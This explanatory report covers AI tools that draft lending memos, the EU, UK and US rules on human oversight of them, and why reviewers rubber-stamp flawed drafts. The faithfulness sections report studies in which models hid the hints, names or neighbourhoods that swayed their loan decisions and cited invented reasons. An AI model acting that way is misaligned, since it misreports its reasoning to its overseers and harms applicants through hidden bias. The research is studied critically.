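The EU's AI Act instead regulates AI systems according to their intended use. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains that the Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Two articles of the Act deal with human oversight.

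Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. The Act doesn't settle whether this kind of oversight works, which is an empirical question.

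Article 26 applies to the deployer, in this case the lender. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and tell consumers when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The article doesn't mention a reviewer's workload, although "support" would mean little without enough time to read the file.

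Neither article requires a person to decide each application. A lender could refuse consumers automatically and still satisfy Article 14 if a supervisor understands the system and can intervene. Careful review can take a refusal out of GDPR's Article 22, but the tool stays in the AI Act's high-risk category because that category depends on the tool's purpose.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles natural persons, so a drafting tool that profiles applicants cannot qualify, even if drafting a memo for somebody else to approve seems preparatory. Profiling includes automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation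 or reliability, and in the SCHUFA case nobody disputed that credit scoring was profiling.

A tool that drafts an opinion on whether a consumer can repay almost certainly profiles that consumer, while one that copies figures from payslips into a table probably doesn't. A tool is harder to classify if it makes no recommendation but describes an applicant's income as "irregular" or their spending as "high relative to earnings". Those descriptions are evaluations of a person's economic situation, so removing the recommendation from a consumer memo is unlikely, on its own, to take the tool out of the high-risk category.

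These duties have not started yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system placed on the EU market before the new date is covered only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A bank that installs a drafting tool now may therefore keep using it without these duties for some time. How long depends on what counts as a substantial modification, which is hard to settle when suppliers replace a product's underlying language model every few months.

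Loans to companies fall outside the high-risk category, because a company is not a natural person. If the bakery is a limited company, Article 14 does not apply to a tool that drafts its credit memo. If the owner trades in their own name, the borrower is a natural person and the wording seems to cover them. It also seems to cover a tool that assesses whether the owner could honour a personal guarantee. A bank that uses one tool for all its small-business lending may well use it for cases both inside and outside the category.

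### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed the part on automated decisions. Rijo reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, Article 22C sets out safeguards, and Article 22D lets the government make further rules, including rules on which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

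The main change is that a UK lender no longer has to fit a solely automated refusal into one of three exceptions. The lender may automate the decision if it doesn't rely on sensitive data and provides the required safeguards. Under these, the lender must give the applicant information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, set out what it thinks meaningful involvement requires in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and should take into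 account the data behind the decision.

This list covers most of the conditions for owning a decision, including information, competence and the power to depart from the draft. It leaves out time, answerability and whether the reviewer has reasons of their own, though a person who really weighs the data will usually form some. The ICO describes its criteria as non-exhaustive, so a lender shouldn't assume that a reviewer given eight minutes for an hour's work would pass.

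The ICO is stricter about frequency and timing. It expects the reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision, and says that ad hoc spot checks are not enough because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. If a lender's staff examine one automated refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are solely automated. The review must also take place before the lender applies the decision to the person. Helping to design the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement. The ICO wants organisations to record how the reviewer took part.

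In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system analyses customers' spending and repayments and decides in real time whether to offer a higher credit card limit. Nobody looks at an individual case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO says this lacks meaningful human involvement, so the original decision still counts as automated even if a person hears the appeal.

The guidance does not appear to be final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*), and the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September (DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026)). On 13 November, in a report on online advertising, the regulator still called its guidance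 on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming" (ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026)). Lenders can treat the March draft as good evidence of the regulator's thinking, but the details may change.

A lender may be tempted to call its tool "decision support" and ignore the new articles. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, notes that many organisations use such labels. It also cites a government survey of AI adopters in which 84% said they checked automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Those figures are self-reported, and the ICO's work on recruitment gives some reason to doubt them. Many employers described their recruitment tools as supporting human decisions, but the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools were in effect making the decisions, according to the law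 blog Inside Privacy. This doesn't show that lenders behave the same way, but they have the same incentive to describe their tools as decision support.

It makes little sense for a UK lender to use a reviewer who merely signs. The lender could lawfully automate most consumer refusals if it said so and provided the safeguards. Instead, it pays for a member of staff, still makes an automated decision, and probably fails to provide the safeguards because it believes that a person decided.

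### The United States

No general federal rule appears to require a human to decide on consumer or business loans. The OCC's handbook treats automatic approval and refusal as ordinary practice in retail credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal ban on discrimination in lending, has long recognised statistical scoring systems as a way to evaluate applicants. Lenders must still give declined applicants reasons, and banks must document enough to make an informed decision, but software can do much of both.

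Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI, including its use in lending, in every routine bank examination. The agencies had not mandated specific practices and treated the process mainly as fact-finding.

Federal guidance on model risk does not cover AI drafting tools. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, describes good practice for developing, testing and monitoring models, and is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these tools through their own risk management.

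The bakery's memo shows how odd the resulting boundary is. Suppose the bank estimates the bakery's probability of default with a statistical model, divides cash flow by debt payments in a spreadsheet, and has a language model write the case for the loan. The guidance covers only the statistical model. It excludes the spreadsheet as simple arithmetic and the language model under the footnote. The mistake about the insurance payment arose in work the guidance doesn't cover.

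SR 26-2 is not binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the same guidance to national banks, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The OCC added that the agencies planned to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

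In November 2026 the OCC addressed part of the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, following an executive order of September 2026. The framework covers credit decisions along with payments, fraud detection and other bank activities. The OCC says it wrote the document with AI assistance and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Readers have to trust that this review took place, as a loan committee does when it receives a signed memo.

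The OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not even expect banks to assess themselves against it. But examiners may use it to choose their questions, so a bank has good reason to read it.

Section 2.3 of the OCC's framework covers human controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a human in the loop generally reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, while a human on the loop needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Banks may adjust the level of human involvement to the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how easily they can reverse an action, and the volume of work. Based on the law firm's summary, the section doesn't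 specify what the review must include, so it is much less demanding than the ICO's draft.

The OCC also suggests that banks may classify risk by an AI system's potential consequences, the agency transferred to it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model "limited to internal drafting assistance". This is sensible as far as it goes, because a payment agent can send money to the wrong account in seconds, while a faulty memo has no effect until a person acts on it.

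But the example is reassuring only if that person would catch the fault. A tool that drafts the memo and recommends approving a $400,000 loan is officially limited to drafting, but if reviewers always follow its recommendations, it is in practice making the lending decision. A bank may also reason in a circle, classifying its drafting tool as low-risk because people review the drafts, then giving those people little time because the tool is low-risk. An examiner could check whether the review works by asking how often reviewers have found a serious error.

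NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, accused the OCC of ignoring the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons.

Federal fair-lending rules narrowed in 2026. Regulation B had indicated that a lender could be liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The exception was a policy that met a legitimate business need the lender could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule removed disparate impact liability from the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic,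 or design neutral criteria to serve as a proxy for one. The Fair Housing Act and state laws may still impose liability for disparate impact.

The change shifts attention from the pattern of outcomes to how the lender treats each applicant, which affects reviewers as well as software. A reviewer who phones some applicants to ask about a dip in income, but accepts the AI's refusal for others, uses soft information unevenly. If the difference follows race or sex, the reviewer may be treating applicants unlawfully, even if the AI treated everyone alike. This applies to the bakery too, since ECOA covers business credit.

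State supervisors oversee about 79% of US banks. In September 2026 their umbrella organisation published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). California has gone further with privacy rules on automated decision technology, which impose duties from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement counts only if that person can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This standard is close to the European one, but its effect on banks will be limited because California's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

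### One declined application

A nurse applies online for a personal loan of 15,000 in local currency. The nurse's income dropped for three months because of sick leave and has since recovered. An AI tool reads the bank statements, drafts a rationale that calls the income unstable because of illness, and recommends refusal. A reviewer with fifty more files in the queue declines the loan after a minute.

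In the EU, the refusal probably counts as solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR would apply. The reviewer had the authority to change the outcome but can hardly have considered the relevant data in a minute. Because the draft also relies on illness, which is health data, it isn't enough for the lender to argue that automation was necessary for the contract. It would need the nurse's explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and it may well have neither. The AI Act adds no requirements yet. From 2 December 2027, the tool will be high-risk if it comes under the new rules, and the lender will have to assign its oversight to somebody with the training, authority and support to do it.

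In the UK, the same minute would probably fail the ICO's draft criteria. If the rationale had mentioned only the fall in income, the refusal could still be lawful, as long as the lender told the nurse the decision was automated and offered the safeguards. But the rationale also uses the illness, so the stricter conditions for sensitive data apply. The lender may not have noticed either problem if its records list the case as a human decision.

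In the United States, the hurried review breaks no general federal rule, and the bank could have made the decision without a human reviewer. It must send the nurse an adverse-action notice. The nurse might argue that treating every interruption in income as instability is harder on women, who take more leave for pregnancy and care. Regulation B allowed that argument before July 2026, but the CFPB now rejects it under ECOA, so the nurse would have to rely on state law or show that the bank adopted the criterion to disadvantage women. An OCC examiner could ask why the bank thought a minute's review was enough, but has no rule requiring a longer one.

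Suppose the reviewer spends fifteen minutes on the file, sees that the income has recovered, and refuses the loan anyway because the nurse already has large debts. Because a person made the decision, Article 22 and its UK successors no longer apply, and the nurse loses the rights they provide to human intervention and to contest the result. Even if the reviewer was wrong about the debts, the UK rules on automated decisions would give the nurse no way to demand a second look. In the EU, the consumer credit directive would still give the nurse a right to a review, however careful the first reviewer was.

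## Does a drafted rationale give the real reasons?

A bank usually relies on the rationale on file to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, or an auditor why it granted one. An AI-drafted rationale can read well, cite real documents and support the right outcome without giving the reasons that produced the recommendation.

### Four faults in the bakery's memo

A wrong fact is a statement that the file contradicts. Suppose the draft lists the bakery's annual debt payments as 80,000 dollars, but the loan schedules add up to 90,000. The coverage ratio is then 1.50 instead of 1.33, and a reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the draft with the schedules.

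A draft can omit something that matters to the decision even if every sentence in it is true. The bakery's draft, for example, gives the cash flow without mentioning the insurance payment.

A bad inference is a conclusion that the facts don't support. The draft could mention the insurance payment and still project 120,000 for next year. Claims about causes are especially risky. Suppose the bakery's sales rose 15% after it began opening for breakfast, but a rival on the same street also closed that spring. If the draft concludes that breakfast raised sales and that new equipment will raise them further, it overlooks the rival's closure, which may explain the whole increase.

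Language models are prone to this fault when people ask them for practical help. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models six business scenarios, each with a correlation that didn't establish a cause. The models avoided making a causal claim in 91.7% to 100% of replies, depending on the model, when the prompt asked for an academic assessment, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice on the same data. Of the 200 replies to prompts that asked for a recommendation or a rationale, only one avoided a causal claim. The scenarios were about companies' use of AI, not lending, but a lender that requests a credit memo is asking for both a recommendation and a rationale. When a follow-up prompt asked the models to reconsider the causal relationships, every model returned to a cautious answer in at least 71.4% of cases, so the models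 could recognise the problem when prompted.

The fourth fault is an unfaithful rationale, which is plausible but omits what drove the recommendation. Suppose the bakery's file contains a note from a senior manager who is keen to win the customer. The AI recommends approval and cites the coverage ratio, the collateral and the owner's experience. The bank deletes the note and runs the file again, and the AI recommends refusal on the same figures. If this happens consistently over repeated runs, the note made the difference, but the rationale omitted it.

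Faithfulness is separate from correctness. A draft that openly counts the insurance money as regular income is wrong but may well be faithful, and the reviewer can see the mistake. An unfaithful rationale can accompany a sound recommendation, but it still misleads the reviewer, who may spend an hour testing reasons that had no effect on the recommendation.

### How a model comes to give the wrong reasons

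A language model has no separate record of its reasons to draw on when it writes a rationale. Everything in the file, including names, addresses and notes, can affect each word it generates. If the recommendation comes first, the model then generates reasons that fit it, and could have generated equally fluent reasons for the opposite recommendation. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) calls this post-hoc rationalization, meaning that the reasoning justifies an answer instead of explaining how the model reached it.

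Many recent models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This should help, because the answer can then depend on the working. But the manager's note can influence the working too. A model may describe the same ratio of 1.33 as "comfortable" when the note is in the file and "thin" when it isn't, and in both cases the recommendation will follow from the working.

People also give reasons that didn't drive their decisions. A loan officer who approves a loan because they like the applicant may sincerely cite the collateral. But a bank can test a model's stated reasons by changing one detail in the file and running the model again, whereas an officer who has already seen the file can't look at it afresh. Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from such tests.

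### Tests with planted hints

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added cues to test questions, such as a suggestion that an expert favoured a particular answer. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them. Young reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a rate below 20% for what appears to be the same study, so the two summaries probably count different cases.

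Young repeated the experiment with twelve models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Another AI model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models and had almost no relation to their size.

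These figures are higher than the earlier ones, but they depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the 2025 study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying the same cases a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged the supposed earlier answer in only 35.5% of cases and the professor's opinion in 53.9%, compared with 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key. Loan files often contain influences like the first two. Last year's approved memo resembles the earlier answer, and the senior manager's note resembles the professor's opinion.

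Young also compared the working with the final answer that a user sees. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the working in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. Answers to multiple-choice questions may be too short to include much, so the gap could be smaller in a five-page memo. But a memo corresponds to the final answer, so a lender that files it without the working may be discarding the more informative text.

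Some researchers defend chains of thought as a monitoring tool, even though they are imperfect. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can reveal a lot about a model's behaviour without exactly matching its calculations. That is reasonable, and a lender that can see the chain of thought should keep it. But if it doesn't mention a factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor had no influence.

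### Loan files that differ only in the borrower's group

A borrower's name or neighbourhood can also act as a hint. Treating applicants differently because of race is still illegal after the July change on disparate impact, so a rationale that omits such an influence may be misleading, and the influence itself may be unlawful.

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) tested five models from 2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. They presented each applicant once as white and once as Black, with the same income, credit score, debts and loan, and asked what interest rate to offer. On average, every model offered the Black version a higher rate, by between 5 and 32 hundredths of a percentage point. The largest gap adds about $900 a year in interest on the average loan of $285,000. The gaps were generally smaller when the only clue to race was the applicant's university.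 The models could answer only with a number, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have mentioned race in their reasons.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models approve or reject 2,500 synthetic loan applications and varied one attribute at a time. They counted an influence as unstated if it shifted decisions significantly and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because of the debt-to-income ratio and approved the other because good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion as a factor. Across all the applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

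The unstated effects on loans ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. The demographic effects favoured women and minorities, whereas Cook and Kazinnik found the opposite for race. Two models also favoured applications written in a formal tone, which could matter to a bakery owner who writes the way they talk. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the automated edits may sometimes have changed more than the intended attribute. Even so, a lender can't assume it knows which applicants its own tool favours.

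Nearly equal approval rates for two groups don't show that a rationale gives the real reasons for a decision. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage files that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the files with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. But in 22 pairs the decision changed with the name, 12 times in favour of the white name and 10 times in favour of the Black one, so the effects almost cancelled out in the average. A rationale for any of those 22 refusals that cited only the finances would have left out the detail that changed the result.

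Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in a personal capacity, also measured how the model's internal calculations differed between the two sets of names. They amplified that difference and added it back partway through the calculations. At the highest strengths, this turned almost all of a sample of 32 approvals for white-named applicants into refusals. The result shows that the model retains information about race that could affect its decisions, which nobody would learn from reading its output. It doesn't show that race drives the model's ordinary decisions, because the researchers added the signal artificially.

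The largest gaps come from a test that varied neighbourhoods instead of names. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with large minority populations. The researchers ran each application through four small models twice, once with its own neighbourhood's data and once with data from a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models refused the minority-area version significantly more often. The widest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic areas in New York.

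The models also had to choose their reasons from a standard list of nine, and these changed with the neighbourhood even when the model refused both versions:

- One model cited poor credit history for 52.6% of applications from Black areas in Georgia and for 45.9% of the same applications with a white area's data. The files contained no credit history at all.
- Three models cited collateral more often for minority areas, although the ratio of loan to property value was identical.
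- The fourth test model, Mistral, showed almost no gap in refusals. For Hispanic areas in New York, however, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of refusals, against 7.7% for the white-area versions.

A lender that compared only approval rates would have judged Mistral acceptable. However, the files lacked credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues also explicitly gave the models the area's minority share, and their models were much smaller than those a bank would probably choose.

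Telling a model to be fair had mixed results. When Agarwal and colleagues instructed the models to ignore neighbourhood data, one model's average gap fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but when they told the same model to act as a fair-lending examiner, its gap grew to 14.1. A general instruction to comply with the law increased the number of comparisons in which the models gave "other" as a reason disproportionately for minority areas, from 20 to 35 out of 60. Cook and Kazinnik had more success by adjusting the model's internal calculations to counteract the signal for race, which cut disparities by 33% on average and by up to 70%. This method requires access to the model's inner workings, which a bank that rents a model through a supplier usually won't have.

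None of these experiments included a human reviewer or a commercial drafting tool. They support the claim that written reasons can hide an influence better than they support any estimate of how large that influence is in bank lending today.

### Reasons written before the decision

The AI writes the rationale before the reviewer has decided anything, so even a perfectly faithful draft can only record what produced the AI's recommendation. It becomes a record of the reviewer's reasons if the reviewer tests the AI's reasons and adopts them, or changes the text to match their own.

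Suppose the bakery's reviewer spots the insurance payment, recalculates coverage at 1.11 and approves the loan as an exception because the owner has just signed a three-year contract to supply a hotel. If the reviewer doesn't edit the draft, the file will show a loan that met policy at 1.33. The decision was careful and the reviewer owned it, but the rationale is false. A colleague who reviews the loan next year won't know that repayment depends on the hotel contract.

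A reviewer can also make an unfaithful draft accurate by adopting its reasons. The AI might recommend approval because of the manager's note but cite the collateral. If the reviewer then inspects the collateral and approves the loan on that basis, the rationale gives the real reason for the decision. This holds only if the reviewer would have refused the loan had the collateral been poor. If the reviewer approves mainly because the AI recommended it, the note still influences the decision without appearing in the rationale. A persuasive explanation makes this more likely.

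A signature doesn't show which of these cases occurred. The file would need to record what the AI drafted, what the reviewer changed and when the reviewer reached a decision.

### What the lender must tell the applicant

US law requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a machine decided. An adverse-action notice must state the principal reasons specifically, and they must accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored", according to the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023). Under Regulation B, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant, so an AI that lists every conceivable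 weakness is no safer than one that lists too few.

The CFPB explained how these rules apply to AI in two now-withdrawn circulars. Circular 2022-03 dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 said that lenders could not pick reasons from the checklist in the official sample forms when those reasons weren't accurate or specific, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. In the notice, the bureau said that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that much of its guidance went beyond the law. But it didn't dispute the analysis in any particular document, according to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive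 Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

The regulation still applies, although the circulars that interpreted it have been withdrawn. Lenders no longer have a clear official warning against picking an inaccurate reason from a checklist, but they must still give the actual principal reasons. This requirement also covers business loans like the bakery's. A copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 24 August 2026, includes separate sample notices for business applicants.

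In the leading EU case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain data about her, and supplied a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information didn't match the profiling behind the refusal.

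The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. If the real profile differed from the one the claimant received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation doesn't satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

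The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A lender using a language model could find this out by altering the data and running the file again. Asking the model what would have changed its recommendation is less reliable, because the reply is also generated text and may be no more faithful to the real reasons than the original rationale.

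The EU judgment applies only to automated decisions under Article 22, so it covers a refusal that a reviewer rubber-stamped but not one that a person really made. The American duty applies to both, so a US lender must find out the real reasons even when the reviewer disagreed with the AI.

### A decline letter for the bakery

Suppose the reviewer finds the insurance payment and refuses the $400,000 loan because recurring cash flow covers the debt payments only 1.11 times. The bank's AI then drafts the letter from the memo. The memo argued for approval, so it contains no reason for a refusal, only a short list of risks, including that used ovens are hard to resell. The letter gives the principal reason as "insufficient collateral".

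The owner offers a second property as security, pays for a valuation and applies again. The bank refuses again, because the property doesn't improve the bakery's cash flow. An accurate letter would have said that the bakery's cash flow, excluding a one-off insurance payment of 20,000, was too low to cover the proposed debt payments. The owner could then have asked for a smaller loan or a longer term, or shown that the bank had misread the payment. The reviewer knew why they had refused, so they could have prevented the mistake by reading the letter.

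A false explanation is harder to prevent when the reviewer has no reasons of their own. Suppose instead that the AI recommends refusal because of the bakery's neighbourhood but cites the collateral, and the reviewer signs after a minute. The letter, the memo and the recommendation all match, and the reviewer has no independent reasons to check them against. The bank will have sent a false explanation without anyone there knowing.

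## Why do reviewers approve wrong recommendations?

A reviewer can spot the insurance payment in a minute by opening the bakery's bank statements, which are in the file. Automation bias is the habit of going along with the machine instead of checking its work. It leads to over-reliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or wrongly delegating a decision to it. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice that would have improved the decision. The same reviewer can accept the AI's bad drafts and override its good ones.

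Five mechanisms could lead a competent reviewer to approve a wrong draft. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, medicine and security screening, and some of it applies to lending better than the rest.

### Starting from the draft's answer

People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to start from that number and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A cautious reviewer who reads that the bakery's cash flow is 120,000 dollars might take off 5,000. That gives a coverage ratio of 1.28, which still meets the policy minimum of 1.25. A reviewer who began with the bank statements and added up only the recurring income would get 100,000.

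A recommendation can also affect how the reviewer reads everything else. A reviewer may see a late tax return as an oversight if they know the AI favours approval, but as a sign of trouble if they know it favours refusal. This is confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes.

Lending experiments show that a machine's assessment shifts people's choices, but they don't show how much of the shift is anchoring, because some of it may be a sensible response to a well-informed adviser. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study outside lending, people discussed questions with a language model. They moved towards the model's guess, but moved less when it was wrong, so they evidently noticed something about the bad guesses, though often not enough to reject them.

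### Trust in a tool that is usually right

Every sound draft gives a reviewer some reason to check the next one less closely. This is reasonable up to a point, since checking takes time. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes what can happen when operators stop questioning a system that usually works. Pilots have followed incorrect cockpit alerts although their instruments contradicted them, and military operators have accepted automated threat classifications despite evidence that the system was wrong.

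This kind of trust is harder to correct in lending because a loan can take years to go bad, whereas a pilot who follows a false alert may find out within minutes. Until the loan goes bad, a reviewer who missed the bakery's insurance payment will remember that memo as another good one, so each error they miss can increase their confidence in the tool.

Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders and industry observers had started to worry about "automation complacency", in which inattentive workers miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. Trevor Barran, who runs a company that connects smaller businesses with specialty lenders, sometimes hears executives say "the LLM [large language model] said I should do this", according to American Banker's *Experts warn banks about the dangers of overreliance on AI*. These accounts describe fears and overheard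 remarks, and neither counts missed errors. The executives Barran quotes may also have checked the advice before repeating it.

Some lending professionals expect to check AI recommendations less over time. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which Italian finance staff said they would use an AI's recommendations more as they saw them succeed. Although this is a stated intention, it comes from people who work in the field.

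Boredom is probably a bigger danger for a reviewer who reads finished memos all day than for a customer adviser who meets applicants and collects their documents. The reviewer's job is more like that of a pilot watching an autopilot. HIIG found that several employees usually take part in a German lending decision, and that they often intervene actively instead of only monitoring an automated system.

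### Rare errors and short deadlines

Better drafting tools can make the remaining errors harder to catch. The careful reviewer in the earlier example catches 60% of wrong drafts and needlessly overrides 10% of correct ones. When 10 drafts in 100 were wrong, that reviewer made 15 overrides, 6 of them justified. If the bank improves the tool so that only 1 draft in 100 is wrong, and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the reviewer will make an average of 10.5 overrides per 100 drafts, of which only 0.6 are justified.

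The reviewer is as careful as before, but about 94% of their objections are now mistaken. Colleagues will notice, and the reviewer will probably learn to let doubts pass, which lowers the detection rate. The bank may accept the lower rate, because with 9.9 needless overrides for every 0.6 errors caught, the review pays only if a missed error costs at least 16.5 times as much as a needless override.

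Experiments on visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Airport screeners have this difficulty with weapons, and radiologists with tumours. Credit reviewers may similarly miss wrong recommendations when these are rare, but this is an analogy, since a screener looks for an object in an image, while a reviewer may have to notice that a fact is missing from a memo.

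Reviewers who are short of time are likely to skip the slowest checks first. With eight minutes for a memo, a reviewer can still compare the ratio of 1.33 with the minimum of 1.25, which takes seconds, but will probably not find out what the 120,000 consists of, which takes longer. The errors they miss will then tend to be the ones that are slow to check, however serious they are. The evidence for this, too, comes mainly from other fields and from accounts of overworked staff, such as the Polish job advisers. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment said that being correct mattered more to them than being fast, but it is easier to put accuracy first with twelve choices to make than with sixty memos to review.

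### Unequal blame

Reviewers usually have to explain their decision only when they override the AI. A German participant told Gaudeul and colleagues that staff could follow an AI's suggestion about the risk of a loan, or depart from it if they had a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer and found them credible. This rule, like a compulsory report after each override, encourages reviewers to agree with the AI when they have a doubt they can't yet put into words.

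Reviewers also risk more blame for overriding a recommended refusal than for accepting it. If a reviewer overrides the refusal and the borrower defaults, the file shows that the reviewer chose to lend. If the reviewer accepts a wrong refusal, the bank will probably never find out, because nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Fear of blame should therefore push reviewers most strongly towards accepting wrong refusals. It gives them less reason to accept a wrong approval, because a reviewer who refuses the loan can't be blamed for a default, though they may have to face a disappointed customer and the colleague who brought in the business.

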